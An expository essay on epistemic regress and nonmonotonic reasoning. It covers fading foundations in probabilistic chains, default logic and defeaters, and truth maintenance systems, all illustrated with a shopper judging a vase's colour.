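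In other chains the ground's influence never disappears, because the links get closer to certainty the further back we go. With Barbara, we multiplied that influence by 0.95 at every link. Suppose we instead multiply it by 3/4 at the first link, 8/9 at the second, 15/16 at the third, and so on. The product falls towards 1/2 but never below it, so the ground keeps at least half of its influence however far away it is. In an example from Atkinson and Peijnenburg, the conclusion of a very long chain of this kind has a probability of about 0.875 if the ground is true and 0.375 if it is false. Without a ground, the links don't determine a single probability for the conclusion. Lewis was wrong to think that such a chain would give the conclusion a probability of 0, but he would have been right to say that it needs a foundation.

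This happens only if, as we go back along the chain, the probability of each claim approaches 1 if the next is true and 0 if the next is false, and both do so fast enough. Roughly, their distances from those limits must shrink faster than 1/n, where n is the number of links back. In the extreme case, each claim is true exactly when the next one is, so the conclusion is just as probable as the ground, however long the chain is.

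The fading of foundations therefore matters to Lewis, who thought that evidence usually makes its conclusions only probable, but it does not threaten a philosopher like Descartes, who hoped to deduce the rest of his knowledge from a few certainties.

### Where do the conditional probabilities come from?

The calculation assumes that the biologist knows the 0.99 and the 0.04. Van Cleve noticed that Lewis could be read as requiring certainty about such figures, that is, certainty that the evidence B makes A probable to a given degree, rather than certainty about B itself. Atkinson and Peijnenburg argue that the two readings are equivalent. Whether or not they are, the biologist doesn't need to be certain of her figures, or even to have exact ones. If she knows only that the first is between 0.985 and 0.995 and the second between 0.03 and 0.05, she can still calculate that the probability for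 an endless chain is between 0.67 and 0.91.

That is a wide range for such small uncertainties, though. As the ground's influence fades, the conditional probabilities matter more, so the biologist has to know them rather well.

She presumably learned these conditional probabilities by experiment, perhaps by finding that 990 of 1,000 daughters of mothers with the trait had it too. Atkinson and Peijnenburg say that this is how their chains make contact with the world, and how they differ from a fairy tale about a heritable power to turn princes into frogs. They add that conditional probabilities are unlike the basic beliefs of traditional foundationalism, because they only describe what to expect *if* something else is the case. This is true of the figure of 0.99, but to get it the biologist had to make a thousand judgments like "this one has the trait", which aren't conditional.

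William Roche, reviewing *Fading Foundations*, notes that the book takes no side in the dispute over how experience justifies beliefs. It assumes that the conditional probabilities have some justification and shows how to get more justification from them, in some surprising ways. Roche admires the book and intends this as a clarification rather than a criticism.

Atkinson and Peijnenburg also allow us to question the conditional probabilities. Each could be the conclusion of a further chain with its own conditional probabilities, and they argue that the influence of any foundations fades in the resulting network too. But this only postpones the question of how observation comes in, since at every stage the result still depends on figures that the calculation doesn't supply.

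### Finite minds

Nobody can hold an endless chain of reasons in their head. Jeremy Gwiazda objected that calculating the sum of an endless series isn't the same as giving endlessly many reasons. We can finish the calculation in a minute, but we could never finish giving the reasons.

Atkinson and Peijnenburg reply that nobody needs to finish the chain of reasons. A person can decide how precise an answer she wants and give reasons until the ground could no longer make a difference she cares about. With 0.99 and 0.04, it takes 90 links before the ground makes a difference of less than 0.01. That is too many for most people, so they have to accept a rougher answer. With 0.95 and 0.45, 7 links would be enough.

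This is a good answer to the worry about finite minds, but it oddly implies that foundations fade fastest where the reasons are weakest. The ground fades faster in the second case because each claim depends less on the next. A daughter has a 45 percent chance of having the trait even if her mother lacked it, so learning about the mother tells us less. A person who stops early in such a chain is relying mostly on that 45 percent chance.

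### Does the number justify anyone?

A chain in which every claim supports the next can end in a conclusion that is almost certainly false. If Barbara descends from an endless line of mothers, and each daughter has a trait with probability 0.02 when her mother had it and 0.01 when she didn't, then each link raises the probability of the next, but Barbara has only about a 1 percent chance of having the trait. Atkinson and Peijnenburg agree that this kind of support isn't enough for justification. They say that something more is necessary, but that they don't know what.

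Others doubt that the calculation has much to do with justification. Podlaskowski and Smith (2014), in *Probabilistic regresses and the availability problem for infinitism*, imagine a man, Carl, who is brilliant at calculating probabilities but can't understand some of the claims in the chain. Carl can work out the right number, yet it would be strange to say that those claims are his reasons. Atkinson and Peijnenburg agree that Carl isn't justified. They hold that a person who gives probable reasons has to respect the rules of probability, but they don't claim that this is enough for justification.

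*A Note Concerning Infinite Regresses of Deferred Justification* presses the objection further by asking what the biologist's belief rests on. She might deduce that the probability is 0.8 from the conditional probabilities, in a few lines of algebra. The algebra is about an endless series of ancestors, but she hasn't used an endless series of reasons. A foundationalist can accept her reasoning, as long as she has good reason to believe the conditional probabilities. Alternatively, she might believe that Barbara has the trait because the mother did, that the mother did because the grandmother did, and so on. Then each of her reasons depends on another that she still has to justify. Somebody could calculate a figure of 0.8, but that doesn't help her because she isn't relying on the calculation.

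This seems right, so Barbara's case doesn't show that an endless chain of reasons can justify a belief. *Infinite Epistemic Regress and Internalism* similarly concludes that Atkinson and Peijnenburg fail to address the traditional regress problem of how any belief comes to be justified. *Infinitism* (2024) makes an argument similar to Turri's reply to Peter Klein, that coherentists as well as foundationalists can explain how further reasons add to a person's justification.

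None of these objections repairs Lewis's argument. A foundationalist can still say that the biologist's reasons have to start somewhere, perhaps with her judgments about the thousand daughters in her experiment. But Lewis required those judgments to be certain because he thought the probabilities would otherwise shrink to nothing, and that doesn't happen. If the biologist has misjudged a few of the daughters, her 0.99 is slightly off, and so is her 0.8.

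## What happens to an inference when one of its premises is withdrawn?

A biologist who finds that she misjudged a few bacteria can adjust her figures and carry on, but most everyday reasoning doesn't use figures. Once the shopper withdraws "the vase is red", she loses her argument that it will match her tablecloth. The vase may still match, and she may have another reason to think so, for instance if her sister owns the same vase and cloth and they match. (Tracing everything that depended on a withdrawn premise is a separate problem, which programmers tackle by recording which conclusions depend on which premises.) It is less clear what losing the argument has to do with the rules of logic, or whether she could have avoided it by choosing her premises better.

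### Monotonicity

Write Γ for a set of premises and Γ ⊢ A for "A follows from Γ". A logic is monotonic if it meets this condition:

If Γ ⊢ A, then Γ ∪ Δ ⊢ A, for every set of statements Δ.

Here Γ ∪ Δ contains everything in Γ and everything in Δ, so if some premises yield a conclusion, every larger set that includes them yields it too. Morgan (2000), in *The Nature of Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, notes that the word comes from mathematics, where a function is (weakly) monotonic if its value never falls as its input grows. Deductive logic is monotonic because A follows deductively from Γ when A is true in every possible situation where all of Γ is true. Adding a premise can only rule out some of those situations, and A is still true in the rest.

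Monotonicity requires that adding premises never removes a conclusion, but it allows conclusions to be lost when a premise is withdrawn. "The vase is red" and "anything red matches my tablecloth" together imply that the vase matches, while the second statement alone does not. So a shopper who withdraws the first statement, and with it the conclusion, hasn't found an exception to monotonicity.

Someone who sticks to deduction can keep her conclusions for good only if she never withdraws a premise, though people easily take monotonicity to mean that deduction alone is enough. A mathematician working from fixed axioms can come close to never withdrawing a premise, but a shopper can't.

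The shopper's premises are distinct from the information she has received. The assistant's remark added to her information but led her to drop a premise. Someone who compared only her information with her conclusions would see that she gave up a conclusion after learning more, and would call her reasoning nonmonotonic. But every step from her premises to her conclusions was deductive.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) describes a formal version of this, which it calls corrective reasoning. The reasoner uses only deduction, but she sets aside any premise that helps to produce a contradiction. Suppose the shopper's notebook has two entries, "the vase is red and costs £30" and "the bowl is blue and costs £20". She deduces both prices, then adds "the vase is not red". This contradicts the first entry, so she sets aside both that entry and the new one. She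 keeps the price of the bowl but loses the price of the vase, though nobody had questioned it. She would have kept it if she had written the vase's colour and price as separate entries, so the result depends on how she divides the information into entries.

### Three ways to reason about a vase

The shopper could arrange her reasoning in at least three ways, which differ in what she may give up.

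| Arrangement | Her premise | How she gets to "the vase is red" | What she does on hearing about the lamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed premises, deductive rules | "The vase is red", which she may never drop | It is already a premise | She goes on believing that the vase is red and will match |
| Revisable premises, deductive rules | "The vase is red", which she may drop | It is already a premise | She drops the premise, and the match goes with it |
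| Fixed premises, defeasible rules | "I saw the vase as red", which she may never drop | She uses the rule that what she sees as red is normally red | She keeps the premise and stops applying the rule |

Fixed premises with deductive rules suit mathematics. Modgil and Prakken observe in *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* that nobody can attack the premises or the steps of a proof from the axioms of arithmetic. But the same arrangement makes the shopper ignore the assistant, which is plainly unreasonable. The other two arrangements let her respond sensibly. She can drop the premise, which requires no new logic, or she can keep her premises and use a rule that she can stop applying without breaking it.

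### Default rules and defeaters

The computer scientist Raymond Reiter gave the best-known account of such rules. Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, was interested in reasoners with incomplete information, and he described the conclusions they reach by default as "beliefs which may well be modified or rejected by subsequent observations". A default rule has three parts:

- a *prerequisite*, which the reasoner must believe: "I saw the vase as red";
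- one or more *justifications*, which must be consistent with what she believes: "the lamps are ordinary";
- a *consequent*, which she may then conclude: "the vase is red".

The shopper can use the rule without evidence that the lamps are ordinary, as long as she has no belief that contradicts this. From "I saw the vase as red" alone, she can infer "the vase is red". If she adds the premise "the lamps are red", the rule no longer lets her infer anything about the vase's colour. Adding a premise removes a conclusion, so this reasoning violates the monotonicity condition.

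Reasoning of this kind is common. When a travel agent looks in a flight database and finds no direct flight from Oshkosh to Minsk, she tells the customer that there isn't one. Her only reason is that the database doesn't list one, and she would change her answer if somebody added one.

Unlike a deductive rule, a default rule can be applied only if its justifications are consistent with everything the reasoner believes, including beliefs she got from default rules. Reiter therefore looks for a stable set of beliefs, called an *extension*. It contains the premises and whatever follows from them, together with the consequents of exactly those defaults that apply when we check them against the whole set. Sometimes no such set exists, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* shows. Robert says that the elephant beside him looks pink, but his colour vision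 becomes unreliable near pink elephants. If we trust Robert, the elephant is pink, so we shouldn't trust him. If we don't trust him, we have no reason to think that the elephant is pink, and so no reason not to trust him.

The philosopher John Pollock developed a similar theory in terms of reasons. Pollock (1994), in *Justification and Defeat*, calls a reason *prima facie* if it supports its conclusion without entailing it. A *defeater* is information that takes away the reason's force. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to believe that the conclusion is false, such as a label under the vase that reads "white glaze". An *undercutting* defeater attacks the connection between the reason and the conclusion. Pollock's own example is the red lamps, which give the shopper no reason to think that the vase isn't red but do give her a reason to doubt that it would look red only if it were. Pollock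 says that other writers sometimes overlooked undercutting defeaters. He also notes that his reasons closely match Reiter's rules, because the justifications of a default can state that none of the known defeaters is present.

The difference affects what the shopper should believe. After the remark about the lamps, she should have an open mind about the colour. If instead she finds the label, and the lamps are ordinary, she has a reason for each of two conflicting conclusions. In Reiter's system this gives two extensions, one in which the vase is red and one in which it is white. *Credulous* reasoners pick one, and *skeptical* reasoners accept neither conclusion. Pollock thinks credulous reasoners are wrong. If one friend tells you it is raining and another, equally reliable, tells you it is sunny, it would be silly to choose to believe it is raining. He allows that we may pick at random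 between two equally good picnic sites, because that is a decision about what to do. But a doctor with equal evidence for two diseases may do harm by treating the wrong one, so she needs to recognise that her evidence doesn't settle which disease the patient has.

The cautious premise "I saw the vase as red" has an advantage when a defeater is itself defeated. Suppose the manager tells the shopper that the red lamps were off all day. She can conclude again that the vase is red without going back to look at it, because she never withdrew that premise. If her premise had instead been "the vase is red" and she had withdrawn it, she could not recover it from her remaining premises unless she had separately noted why she believed it.

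### Moving the risk between premises and rules

The shopper replaced a premise she might have to withdraw with one she can keep, plus a default. A chemist can likewise replace "the water is at 25 degrees" with "the thermometer read 25" and the default that thermometers normally give the right temperature. If she learns that the thermometer is broken, she adds a premise that defeats the default, instead of deleting one. A reasoner who treated all her premises this way would only ever add to them, as a mathematician does when she adds axioms, but she would need rules whose conclusions she might have to withdraw.

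The move also works in reverse. Poole, in *A methodology for using a default and abductive reasoning system*, starts from the conjecture that there is nothing wrong with classical logic for representing commonsense knowledge. In his view the mistake is to assume that the only way to use logic is to deduce things from what we know. His program, Theorist, takes a list of facts and a list of possible hypotheses. It adds hypotheses to the facts as long as the result is consistent, and it then uses ordinary deduction. For the vase, we could give it two facts and one hypothesis:

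- Fact: the shopper saw the vase as red.
- Fact: if she saw it as red and the lamps are ordinary, it is red.
- Hypothesis: the lamps are ordinary.

Theorist can consistently assume that the lamps are ordinary, and from this it deduces that the vase is red. If we add the fact that the lamps are not ordinary, it can no longer make that assumption or draw the conclusion. The rule about looks and colours is now a strict conditional, and the risk of error lies in the assumption about the lamps, which the program gives up as soon as a fact contradicts it. Where hypotheses conflict, Theorist predicts only what follows however we choose among them, so it is as cautious as Pollock would like.

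Reiter's method and Poole's give the same answers for the vase, but they can differ in other cases because a strict conditional also supports its contrapositive. Suppose the rule is that vases are normally not cracked. As a default in Reiter's style, it only lets us infer from "this is a vase" that the thing is not cracked. In Theorist it could become the fact "if something is a vase and is normal, it is not cracked", with the hypothesis that any given thing is normal. If we then tell the program only that a parcel contains something cracked, it can assume that the thing is normal and deduce that it isn't a vase. Poole acknowledges that users have to program a default reasoner to get the right answers, and can't just state what is true and expect it to work.

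Modgil and Prakken's ASPIC+, a framework for building systems of arguments, allows two kinds of premise and two kinds of rule. *Axioms* are premises that nobody can attack, while *ordinary premises* are open to attack. *Strict* rules guarantee their conclusions, while *defeasible* rules only create a presumption in favour of them. An opponent can therefore attack an ordinary premise, the conclusion of a defeasible step, or the step itself. She can't attack a strict step, because anyone who rejects its conclusion must reject something that led to it. An attack on a premise or a conclusion also fails if the argument under attack is the stronger one.

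In their example, we believe that John was in Holland Park one morning, and since Holland Park is in London, we deduce that he was in London. But Jan says that he met John in Amsterdam at about the same time. If "John was in Holland Park" is simply one of our premises, Jan's evidence counts against a premise. If our premises are instead that we saw John there while jogging and that our senses are usually accurate, it counts against a conclusion we drew from them. Then we hear that John is a suspect in a robbery in the park that morning, and that Jan is his friend. This undercuts the step from what Jan said to where John was, so we can go back to believing that John was in London. Whether Jan's evidence counted against a premise or an inference depended on how we had written down our reasons.

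Modgil and Prakken consider whether we could do without defeasible rules by adding premises like "our senses functioned normally". They note that critics think such translations give counterintuitive results, as the cracked vase suggests. They also see some merit in describing how people actually argue, which includes jumping to conclusions and then hearing objections. These are good reasons to prefer one description to another, but neither makes our belief about John safer.

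ASPIC+ lets its users decide which premises are axioms. Poole similarly describes the facts in Theorist as whatever its users are not prepared to give up for the sake of some argument, and writes that "one person's facts may be another's hypotheses". In both systems, then, a premise is protected because users treat it as settled, which gives no reason to think that it could never turn out to be false.

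### When the record is wrong

Poole assumes that a reasoner's predictions may be wrong but that her observations are correct. This is a sensible way to set up a program, but "I saw the vase as red" can be false. Perhaps the shopper looked at forty vases that afternoon and is thinking of a different one. If she adds "I didn't see that vase as red" to her fixed premises, they contradict each other. Strictly by Poole's definitions, Theorist would then explain nothing, because no consistent set of assumptions would be left. It would also predict everything, because a prediction must hold in every such set, and there would be none in which it could fail.

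She could avoid the contradiction by making the same move again. Otto Neurath's protocol sentences, with their layers of notes and perceptions, show how far this can be repeated.

| Fixed premise | Rule that leads back to the line above | What would defeat the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The vase is red | None needed | |
| I saw the vase as red | What I see as red is normally red | The lamps were red |
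| I remember seeing it as red | What I remember normally happened | I looked at forty vases that afternoon |
| My diary has an entry about seeing it as red | My diary is normally accurate | My brother wrote the entry as a joke |

Each new premise is harder to overturn than the one above it, but needs one more rule to support a conclusion about the vase. The longer list doesn't make the shopper's belief any riskier, since it only makes explicit that her memory could have failed her. But the list has no obvious end, because she could also have misread the diary. If she stops at how things seem to her at this moment, her premise isn't about any vase, and she will later have to rely on her memory of it.

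### A dilemma

Suppose the shopper can deduce that the vase is red from some premise. "The vase is red" is true whenever that premise is, so the premise can't be more probable than "the vase is red". If she later carries the vase to the window and the probability that it is red drops to 10 percent, the probability of her premise is now at most 10 percent.

1. A later finding could make any claim about the vase's colour improbable.
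2. If a premise entails such a claim, that finding makes the premise at least as improbable.
3. So any premise from which she can deduce the vase's colour is revisable.
4. So if she has a premise that isn't revisable, she can't deduce the vase's colour from it, and needs a defeasible rule to get there.

Premises strong enough to entail the conclusion are therefore open to revision, and anyone who keeps to weaker, more secure premises must rely on rules that can fail. The same is true of premises taken together. In Theorist the shopper deduces the colour from what she saw, a strict conditional and an assumption about the lamps. If the vase turns out to be white, these can't all be true. She can keep any one of them by rejecting another, but she can't keep all three.

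One way out is to draw a weaker conclusion. From "I saw the vase as red" she can deduce "either the vase is red or something misled me", if "something misled me" covers every way a thing could look red without being red. But this won't help her decide whether to buy the vase. The other way out is to reject the first step, as J. L. Austin would have, but the peccaries and the misleading zoologist seem to be good reasons to keep it.

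The dilemma is a problem for classical foundationalists because, even if they find an unrevisable premise about experience, they must still say which rules lead from it to conclusions about the world and what defeats those rules.

### Can a logic be nonmonotonic?

Some critics think this has nothing to do with logic. Israel (1980), in *What's Wrong with Non-Monotonic Logic*, argued that the researchers developing such systems had confused questions about proof with questions about knowledge. Modus ponens, for example, is the rule that takes us from "p" and "if p then q" to "q". He called it "one lousy policy" if taken as advice to believe q whenever you believe the other two, because you may have overwhelming reasons to reject q. Suppose the shopper believes that the vase is red and that anything red matches her tablecloth, but the vase clashes when she puts it on the table. She should give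 up one of her premises rather than conclude that the vase matches, and modus ponens doesn't determine which one. In Israel's view, deductive logic is the only kind there is. It covers what follows from what, and deciding what to believe is a matter for epistemology and the philosophy of science.

He also complained that no mechanical procedure could list all the nonmonotonic consequences of a theory. To apply a default, a reasoner has to establish that its justifications are consistent with her other beliefs, and no general method does this for a rich enough language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that second-order logic has the same defect, and that people now accept it as logic.

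Israel is right about modus ponens, and his distinction explains why the shopper can lose a conclusion without any error in her deductions. But it leaves open whether the rules for deciding what to believe could be systematic enough to count as logic too.

Loui (1986), in *Real Rules of Inference*, thought that rules of inference could be nonmonotonic. He agreed with Israel that AI researchers should read philosophers of science, and he pointed out that those philosophers had been studying nonmonotonic inference for decades as inductive logic. Deductive rules preserve truth, but a reasoner seldom knows which of her premises are true, so she needs rules for accepting statements on the strength of her evidence. Loui cites Keith Lehrer's point that adding evidence never stops us from deducing a statement we could already deduce, but it can stop us from inferring one inductively. Inductive logicians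 have long required a reasoner to use all her relevant evidence, so they expect that she may have to drop a conclusion when more arrives. Loui thinks revisable statements look odd only to people who insist on using tools made for monotonic reasoning.

The requirement to use all of one's evidence also favours more specific generalizations over less specific ones. Suppose that most things that look red are red, but that most things that look red under red lamps are some other colour. A shopper who knows about the lamps should follow the second generalization. Some designers of default systems added a special condition to get this result. Loui shows that the condition is unnecessary, because a shopper who followed the first generalization would be ignoring part of her evidence.

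Most nonmonotonic logics still obey a principle called *cautious monotony*. If some premises yield two conclusions, we can add one of the conclusions to the premises without losing the other. If "I saw the vase as red" yields both "it is red" and "it will match", the shopper can add "it is red" as a premise and still conclude that it will match. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that such shared principles place deductive logic within a larger family of logics. It adds that defeasible logic has uses besides telling people what to believe, such as making plans and working out what a story leaves unsaid.

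### Morgan's proofs and Kyburg's reply

Morgan went further than Israel and offered four proofs that a rational nonmonotonic logic is impossible, though he accepts that people reason nonmonotonically. In his example, his friend Sarah expects the mall to be quiet because it is a Wednesday morning. She remembers that it is discount day for seniors and expects a crowd, then remembers that the health department has warned seniors about flu and expects it to be quiet again. She changes her conclusion twice without rejecting any premise she has stated.

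Morgan's first proof compares how acceptable different sets of statements are to a rational person.

1. A set of statements never becomes more acceptable when we add to it, because a larger set makes at least as many claims.
2. A logic should let us infer A from Γ exactly when, for every rational person, A is at least as acceptable as Γ.
3. Suppose that we can infer A from Γ. Then A is at least as acceptable as Γ, and Γ is at least as acceptable as Γ ∪ Δ.
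4. So A is at least as acceptable as Γ ∪ Δ for every rational person, and we can infer A from Γ ∪ Δ too.

The proof is valid, but a defender of default reasoning has no reason to accept the second step. The shopper might be 99 percent sure that the vase looks red but only 90 percent sure that it is red. Her conclusion is then less acceptable than her premise, even in good light and before anyone mentions lamps. She claims only that the conclusion is likely *given* the premise.

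Another of Morgan's proofs deals with this by using conditional belief. Suppose that we may infer A from Γ when every rational person would find A likely given Γ. Some rational people already know that the lamps are red. Given that the vase looks red, they find it just as likely to be red as someone who doesn't know about the lamps would, given both that it looks red and that the lamps are red. So if the inference from the vase's looking red to its being red is good for everybody, it is still good when we add the premise that the lamps are red.

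This is also correct, and it shows that "it looks red, so it is red" isn't a good inference for everybody. But nobody thought it was, since it is meant for a person who has no other relevant information. If we call an inference logical only when it is good whatever else the reasoner believes, we come close to requiring monotonicity from the start. A defender of nonmonotonic logic can say, as Loui does, that its inferences depend on the reasoner's total evidence.

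In another argument, Morgan supposes that we can prove "if B then A" from a set of premises exactly when we can prove A from those premises together with B.

1. From "it looks red", we infer "it is red".
2. From "it looks red", "it is red" and "the lamps are red", we can trivially infer "it is red".
3. So from "it looks red" and "it is red", we can prove "if the lamps are red, it is red".
4. We already inferred "it is red" from "it looks red", so we can prove this conditional from "it looks red" alone.
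5. So if we add "the lamps are red" to "it looks red", we can prove that the vase is red.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that no nonmonotonic logic can have such a tight link between conditionals and added premises, but holds that none should. The vase example shows why. The shopper believes "if the lamps are red, it is red" only because she believes the vase is red anyway. When she hears about the lamps, she loses her reason for that belief, and so for the conditional, and the last step fails.

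Morgan's own account of Sarah is close to Poole's account of defaults. Morgan thinks that people reason with simplified pictures of the world, which he calls presupposed models, and deduce whatever is true in all of them. When Sarah remembers the flu warning, she changes her models and then uses the same deductive logic as before. He concludes that default rules are rough empirical generalizations and belong with common sense. This seems right for the rule "what I see as red is normally red", since the shopper learned it from experience and could find that it is false of some shop.

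Henry Kyburg replied to Morgan a year later in *Real Logic is Nonmonotonic* (2001). He says in the abstract that Morgan's proofs are mistaken, and that reasoning from presuppositions gives us no framework for constructively criticising anyone's nonmonotonic reasoning. He recommends an inductive logic in which a reasoner accepts statements that are probable enough on her evidence.

The complaint about criticism is serious. One shopper might presuppose that shops have ordinary lamps, and another that they nearly always have red ones. Both deduce correctly from their own pictures, but they reach different conclusions about the vase. To say that one of them reasons better, we have to look at the evidence, such as that 95 of the last 100 shops they visited had ordinary lamps. Morgan would welcome this, because he insists that people should state and test their assumptions about which ways of changing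 a picture lead to the truth. He describes a simple method of looking at the known cases that share the relevant properties and predicting whatever happened in more than half of them.

But to get from the 95 shops to the next one, the shoppers have to make an inference that further information could defeat. If the standard for a good inference of this kind is just another empirical assumption, they will have to test it too, using more inferences of the same kind. Kyburg can agree that the rule about red things is empirical and still treat the principle that takes us from frequencies to new cases as part of logic. That seems the better view, though he then has to say how probable a conclusion must be before we can accept it.

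## How can a reasoner find everything that rested on withdrawn evidence?

The shopper heard about the red lamps before she left the shop, when hardly anything depended on the vase's colour. If she had heard a month later, she might already have believed that the vase would suit her curtains, that the potter used a red glaze, and that her sister, who dislikes red, wouldn't want it as a present. To revise her beliefs correctly, she would have to know which of them came from the look of the vase, and which of those she also had other reasons for.

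A default rule determines whether she may still believe that the vase is red, but it doesn't find the other beliefs that rested on the withdrawn evidence. She could discard all her conclusions and reason again from her remaining premises, but that would be slow for a person and wasteful for a program with thousands of conclusions. In *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979), the American computer scientist Jon Doyle described a program that keeps records so that it doesn't have to start over.

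### Doyle's program

A separate program, the problem solver, draws the conclusions, and Doyle's truth maintenance system only records what each one came from. Similarly, each formula in a spreadsheet refers to the cells it uses, so changing one number updates every total that depends on it and no others.

The system keeps a *node* for each statement and labels it IN if the reasoner currently believes the statement and OUT if she doesn't. A statement and its negation have separate nodes, so a statement can be OUT without the reasoner believing it is false. If "The vase is red" and "The vase is not red" are both OUT, she has no view about whether it is red.

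When the problem solver draws a conclusion, it gives the conclusion's node a *justification*, which consists of two lists of nodes, an IN-list and an OUT-list. The justification is valid when every node on the IN-list is IN and every node on the OUT-list is OUT. A node is IN when it has at least one valid justification. The OUT-list represents the "unless" in a default rule, so the shopper's rule becomes "the vase is red if I saw it as red, unless red lamps lit it".

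| Node | Justification | At first | After the assistant mentions red lamps | After the manager says they were off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I saw the vase as red | Both lists empty | IN | IN | IN |
| Anything red matches my tablecloth | Both lists empty | IN | IN | IN |
| The assistant mentioned red lamps | None until she speaks, then both lists empty | OUT | IN | IN |
| The lamps were off | None until the manager speaks, then both lists empty | OUT | OUT | IN |
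| Red lamps lit the vase | IN-list: the assistant mentioned red lamps. OUT-list: the lamps were off | OUT | IN | OUT |
| The vase is red | IN-list: I saw the vase as red. OUT-list: red lamps lit the vase | IN | OUT | IN |
| The vase will match | IN-list: the vase is red; anything red matches my tablecloth | IN | OUT | IN |

The assistant's remark sets off the following steps.

1. The problem solver gives "the assistant mentioned red lamps" a justification with both lists empty, and the node becomes IN.
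2. The system follows its records forward to every node whose label might depend on this one. It finds "red lamps lit the vase", "the vase is red" and "the vase will match", and clears their labels.
3. It relabels each node once the nodes on its lists have labels. "Red lamps lit the vase" becomes IN. "The vase is red" thereby loses its only valid justification and becomes OUT, and "the vase will match" follows it.

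The system never checks nodes that don't depend on the lamps, such as the vase's price. It also keeps the justifications of OUT nodes, so when the manager speaks, "the vase is red" becomes IN again without new reasoning by the problem solver.

A node can have several justifications. If the shopper has also recorded that her sister's identical vase matches an identical tablecloth, "the vase will match" stays IN even when the look of the vase no longer counts. Suppose instead she thinks only red things match her tablecloth, so that "it will match" is also a reason for "it is red". The two beliefs could then keep each other IN after the look of the vase no longer counts. The system prevents this by requiring every IN node to have a chain of valid justifications that never loops back on itself.

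Some records allow more than one labelling. If the tablecloth is in the drawer unless it is in the wash, and in the wash unless it is in the drawer, either node could be IN. Doyle designed the system to prefer the labelling closest to the current one, but it only approximates this because finding the exact closest labelling can take too long.

### When the vase clashes

Suppose now that nobody has mentioned lamps, and the shopper takes the vase home and finds that it clashes with the tablecloth. "The vase will match" and "the vase clashes" are now both IN. The system doesn't interpret the statements, so the problem solver has to mark them as contradictory by creating a special contradiction node with both of them on its IN-list.

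The system then searches backwards through the records for *assumptions*, which are nodes that are IN because something on an OUT-list is OUT. Doyle called this dependency-directed backtracking. Here the only assumption is "the vase is red", and the system can make it OUT only by making something on its OUT-list IN. It therefore adds a justification for "red lamps lit the vase". This removes the contradiction, but the justification is poor, since the vase may be an awkward shade of red. A careful programmer would also put a vaguer statement, such as "something misled me", on the OUT-list.

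If a contradiction rests on several assumptions, the system drops one that doesn't depend on other assumptions. It also records which beliefs are inconsistent together, so that the problem solver doesn't reach the same contradiction again.

Doyle's system can't drop "anything red matches my tablecloth" here, because that statement has a justification with both lists empty, which makes it a premise. Such a justification doesn't need anything to be IN or OUT, so no change elsewhere can make it invalid. Many people, though, would suspect this statement first. Elio and Pelletier (1997), in *Belief Change as Propositional Update*, gave people an "if" statement, a plain statement and a conclusion drawn from the two, and then contradicted the conclusion. The participants gave up the "if" statement more readily than the plain one.

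If the shopper had entered "the vase is red" in the same way, the contradiction would have rested on premises alone. Doyle (1992) explains in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* that the system then leaves the contradiction node IN, and he complains that many writers wrongly credit the system with keeping beliefs consistent. The shopper can delete a premise by hand, but the program can't reason its way to doing so. It would keep "the vase is green" even if she had typed that in by mistake.

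### Keeping rival views side by side

Doyle's system holds one set of beliefs at a time and has to relabel nodes whenever the reasoner changes her mind. De Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, proposed labelling each statement with the sets of assumptions under which it holds. "The vase is red" would carry the label {the lamps are ordinary}, and "the vase will match" would carry {the lamps are ordinary, anything red matches my tablecloth}. When the shopper hears about the lamps, the labels stay the same, but she stops using the sets that contain "the lamps are ordinary". The program counts a statement as still believed if its label includes a set made up only of assumptions she still accepts.

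De Kleer wanted this for finding faults in electronic circuits, where each assumption is that a particular component works. Suppose components 1 and 2, if both work, put 5 volts at some point in the circuit, and an engineer measures 3. The program records that the two assumptions can't both be true. It keeps the predictions that depend on component 1 alone or on component 2 alone, so the engineer can compare the two possible faults. Predictions about component 3 aren't affected. A contradiction therefore removes only the conclusions that needed both assumptions.

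But the labels can become very long. If a conclusion takes ten steps, and each step can rest on either of two assumptions, its label may need 2¹⁰, or 1,024, sets of assumptions. *CATMS* (DeCoste and Collins, 1991) presents a version designed to avoid this growth. De Kleer's approach also leaves the choice of assumptions to the user or the problem solver.

### Should a belief go when its reasons go?

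Both systems can find what depended on a piece of evidence because they keep a record of every inference. People don't keep such a record, and whether they should is part of a dispute between two theories of belief change.

On the *foundations theory*, a person should hold a belief only as long as she has a satisfactory reason for it, so she should give it up when its recorded reasons are withdrawn. On the *coherence theory*, she should keep a belief, wherever it came from, as long as it fits with her other beliefs and nothing counts against it. These are theories about changing one's mind, and a modest foundationalist about justification needn't accept the foundations theory.

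The philosopher Gilbert Harman defended the coherence theory in *Change in View* (1986). His example is Karen, a student whose aptitude test results show a talent for science and music but not for history or philosophy. This surprises her, since she has done well in history and badly in music. She concludes that her history course must have been easy and that she hadn't worked hard enough at music. Some days later she learns that the results belonged to somebody else and that her own are lost. On the foundations theory, she should drop everything she inferred from the test, including the belief that the history course was easy, while on the coherence theory she may keep the beliefs that still fit together.

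Harman's main argument is about the cost of records.

1. People forget their reasons for most of what they believe.
2. On the foundations theory, a person should give up any belief for which she no longer has a reason.
3. So on that theory people should give up most of their beliefs, which is absurd.
4. People shouldn't try to avoid this by remembering all their reasons, because that would clutter their minds with information they don't need.

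He concludes that a person may go on accepting something "in the absence of a special reason not to". One such reason is a belief that her original grounds were no good. If Karen remembers that the test was her only reason for thinking the history course was easy, Harman agrees that she should stop thinking so. The shopper who hears about the lamps while still in the shop should likewise stop believing that the vase is red. The two theories therefore differ mostly over cases where someone has forgotten where a belief came from.

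Harman's principle that one shouldn't clutter one's mind with trivialities doesn't apply to the reasons for important beliefs, because those reasons aren't trivial. Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota (2022), in *In Defense of Clutter*, point out that Harman used the principle against the view that people ought to believe every logical consequence of their beliefs. It works well there, since someone who believes that the vase is red doesn't also need to believe that the vase is red or the moon is made of cheese. But a doctor who remembers that a patient is allergic to penicillin would do well to remember whether she learned this from a test or from a rumour.

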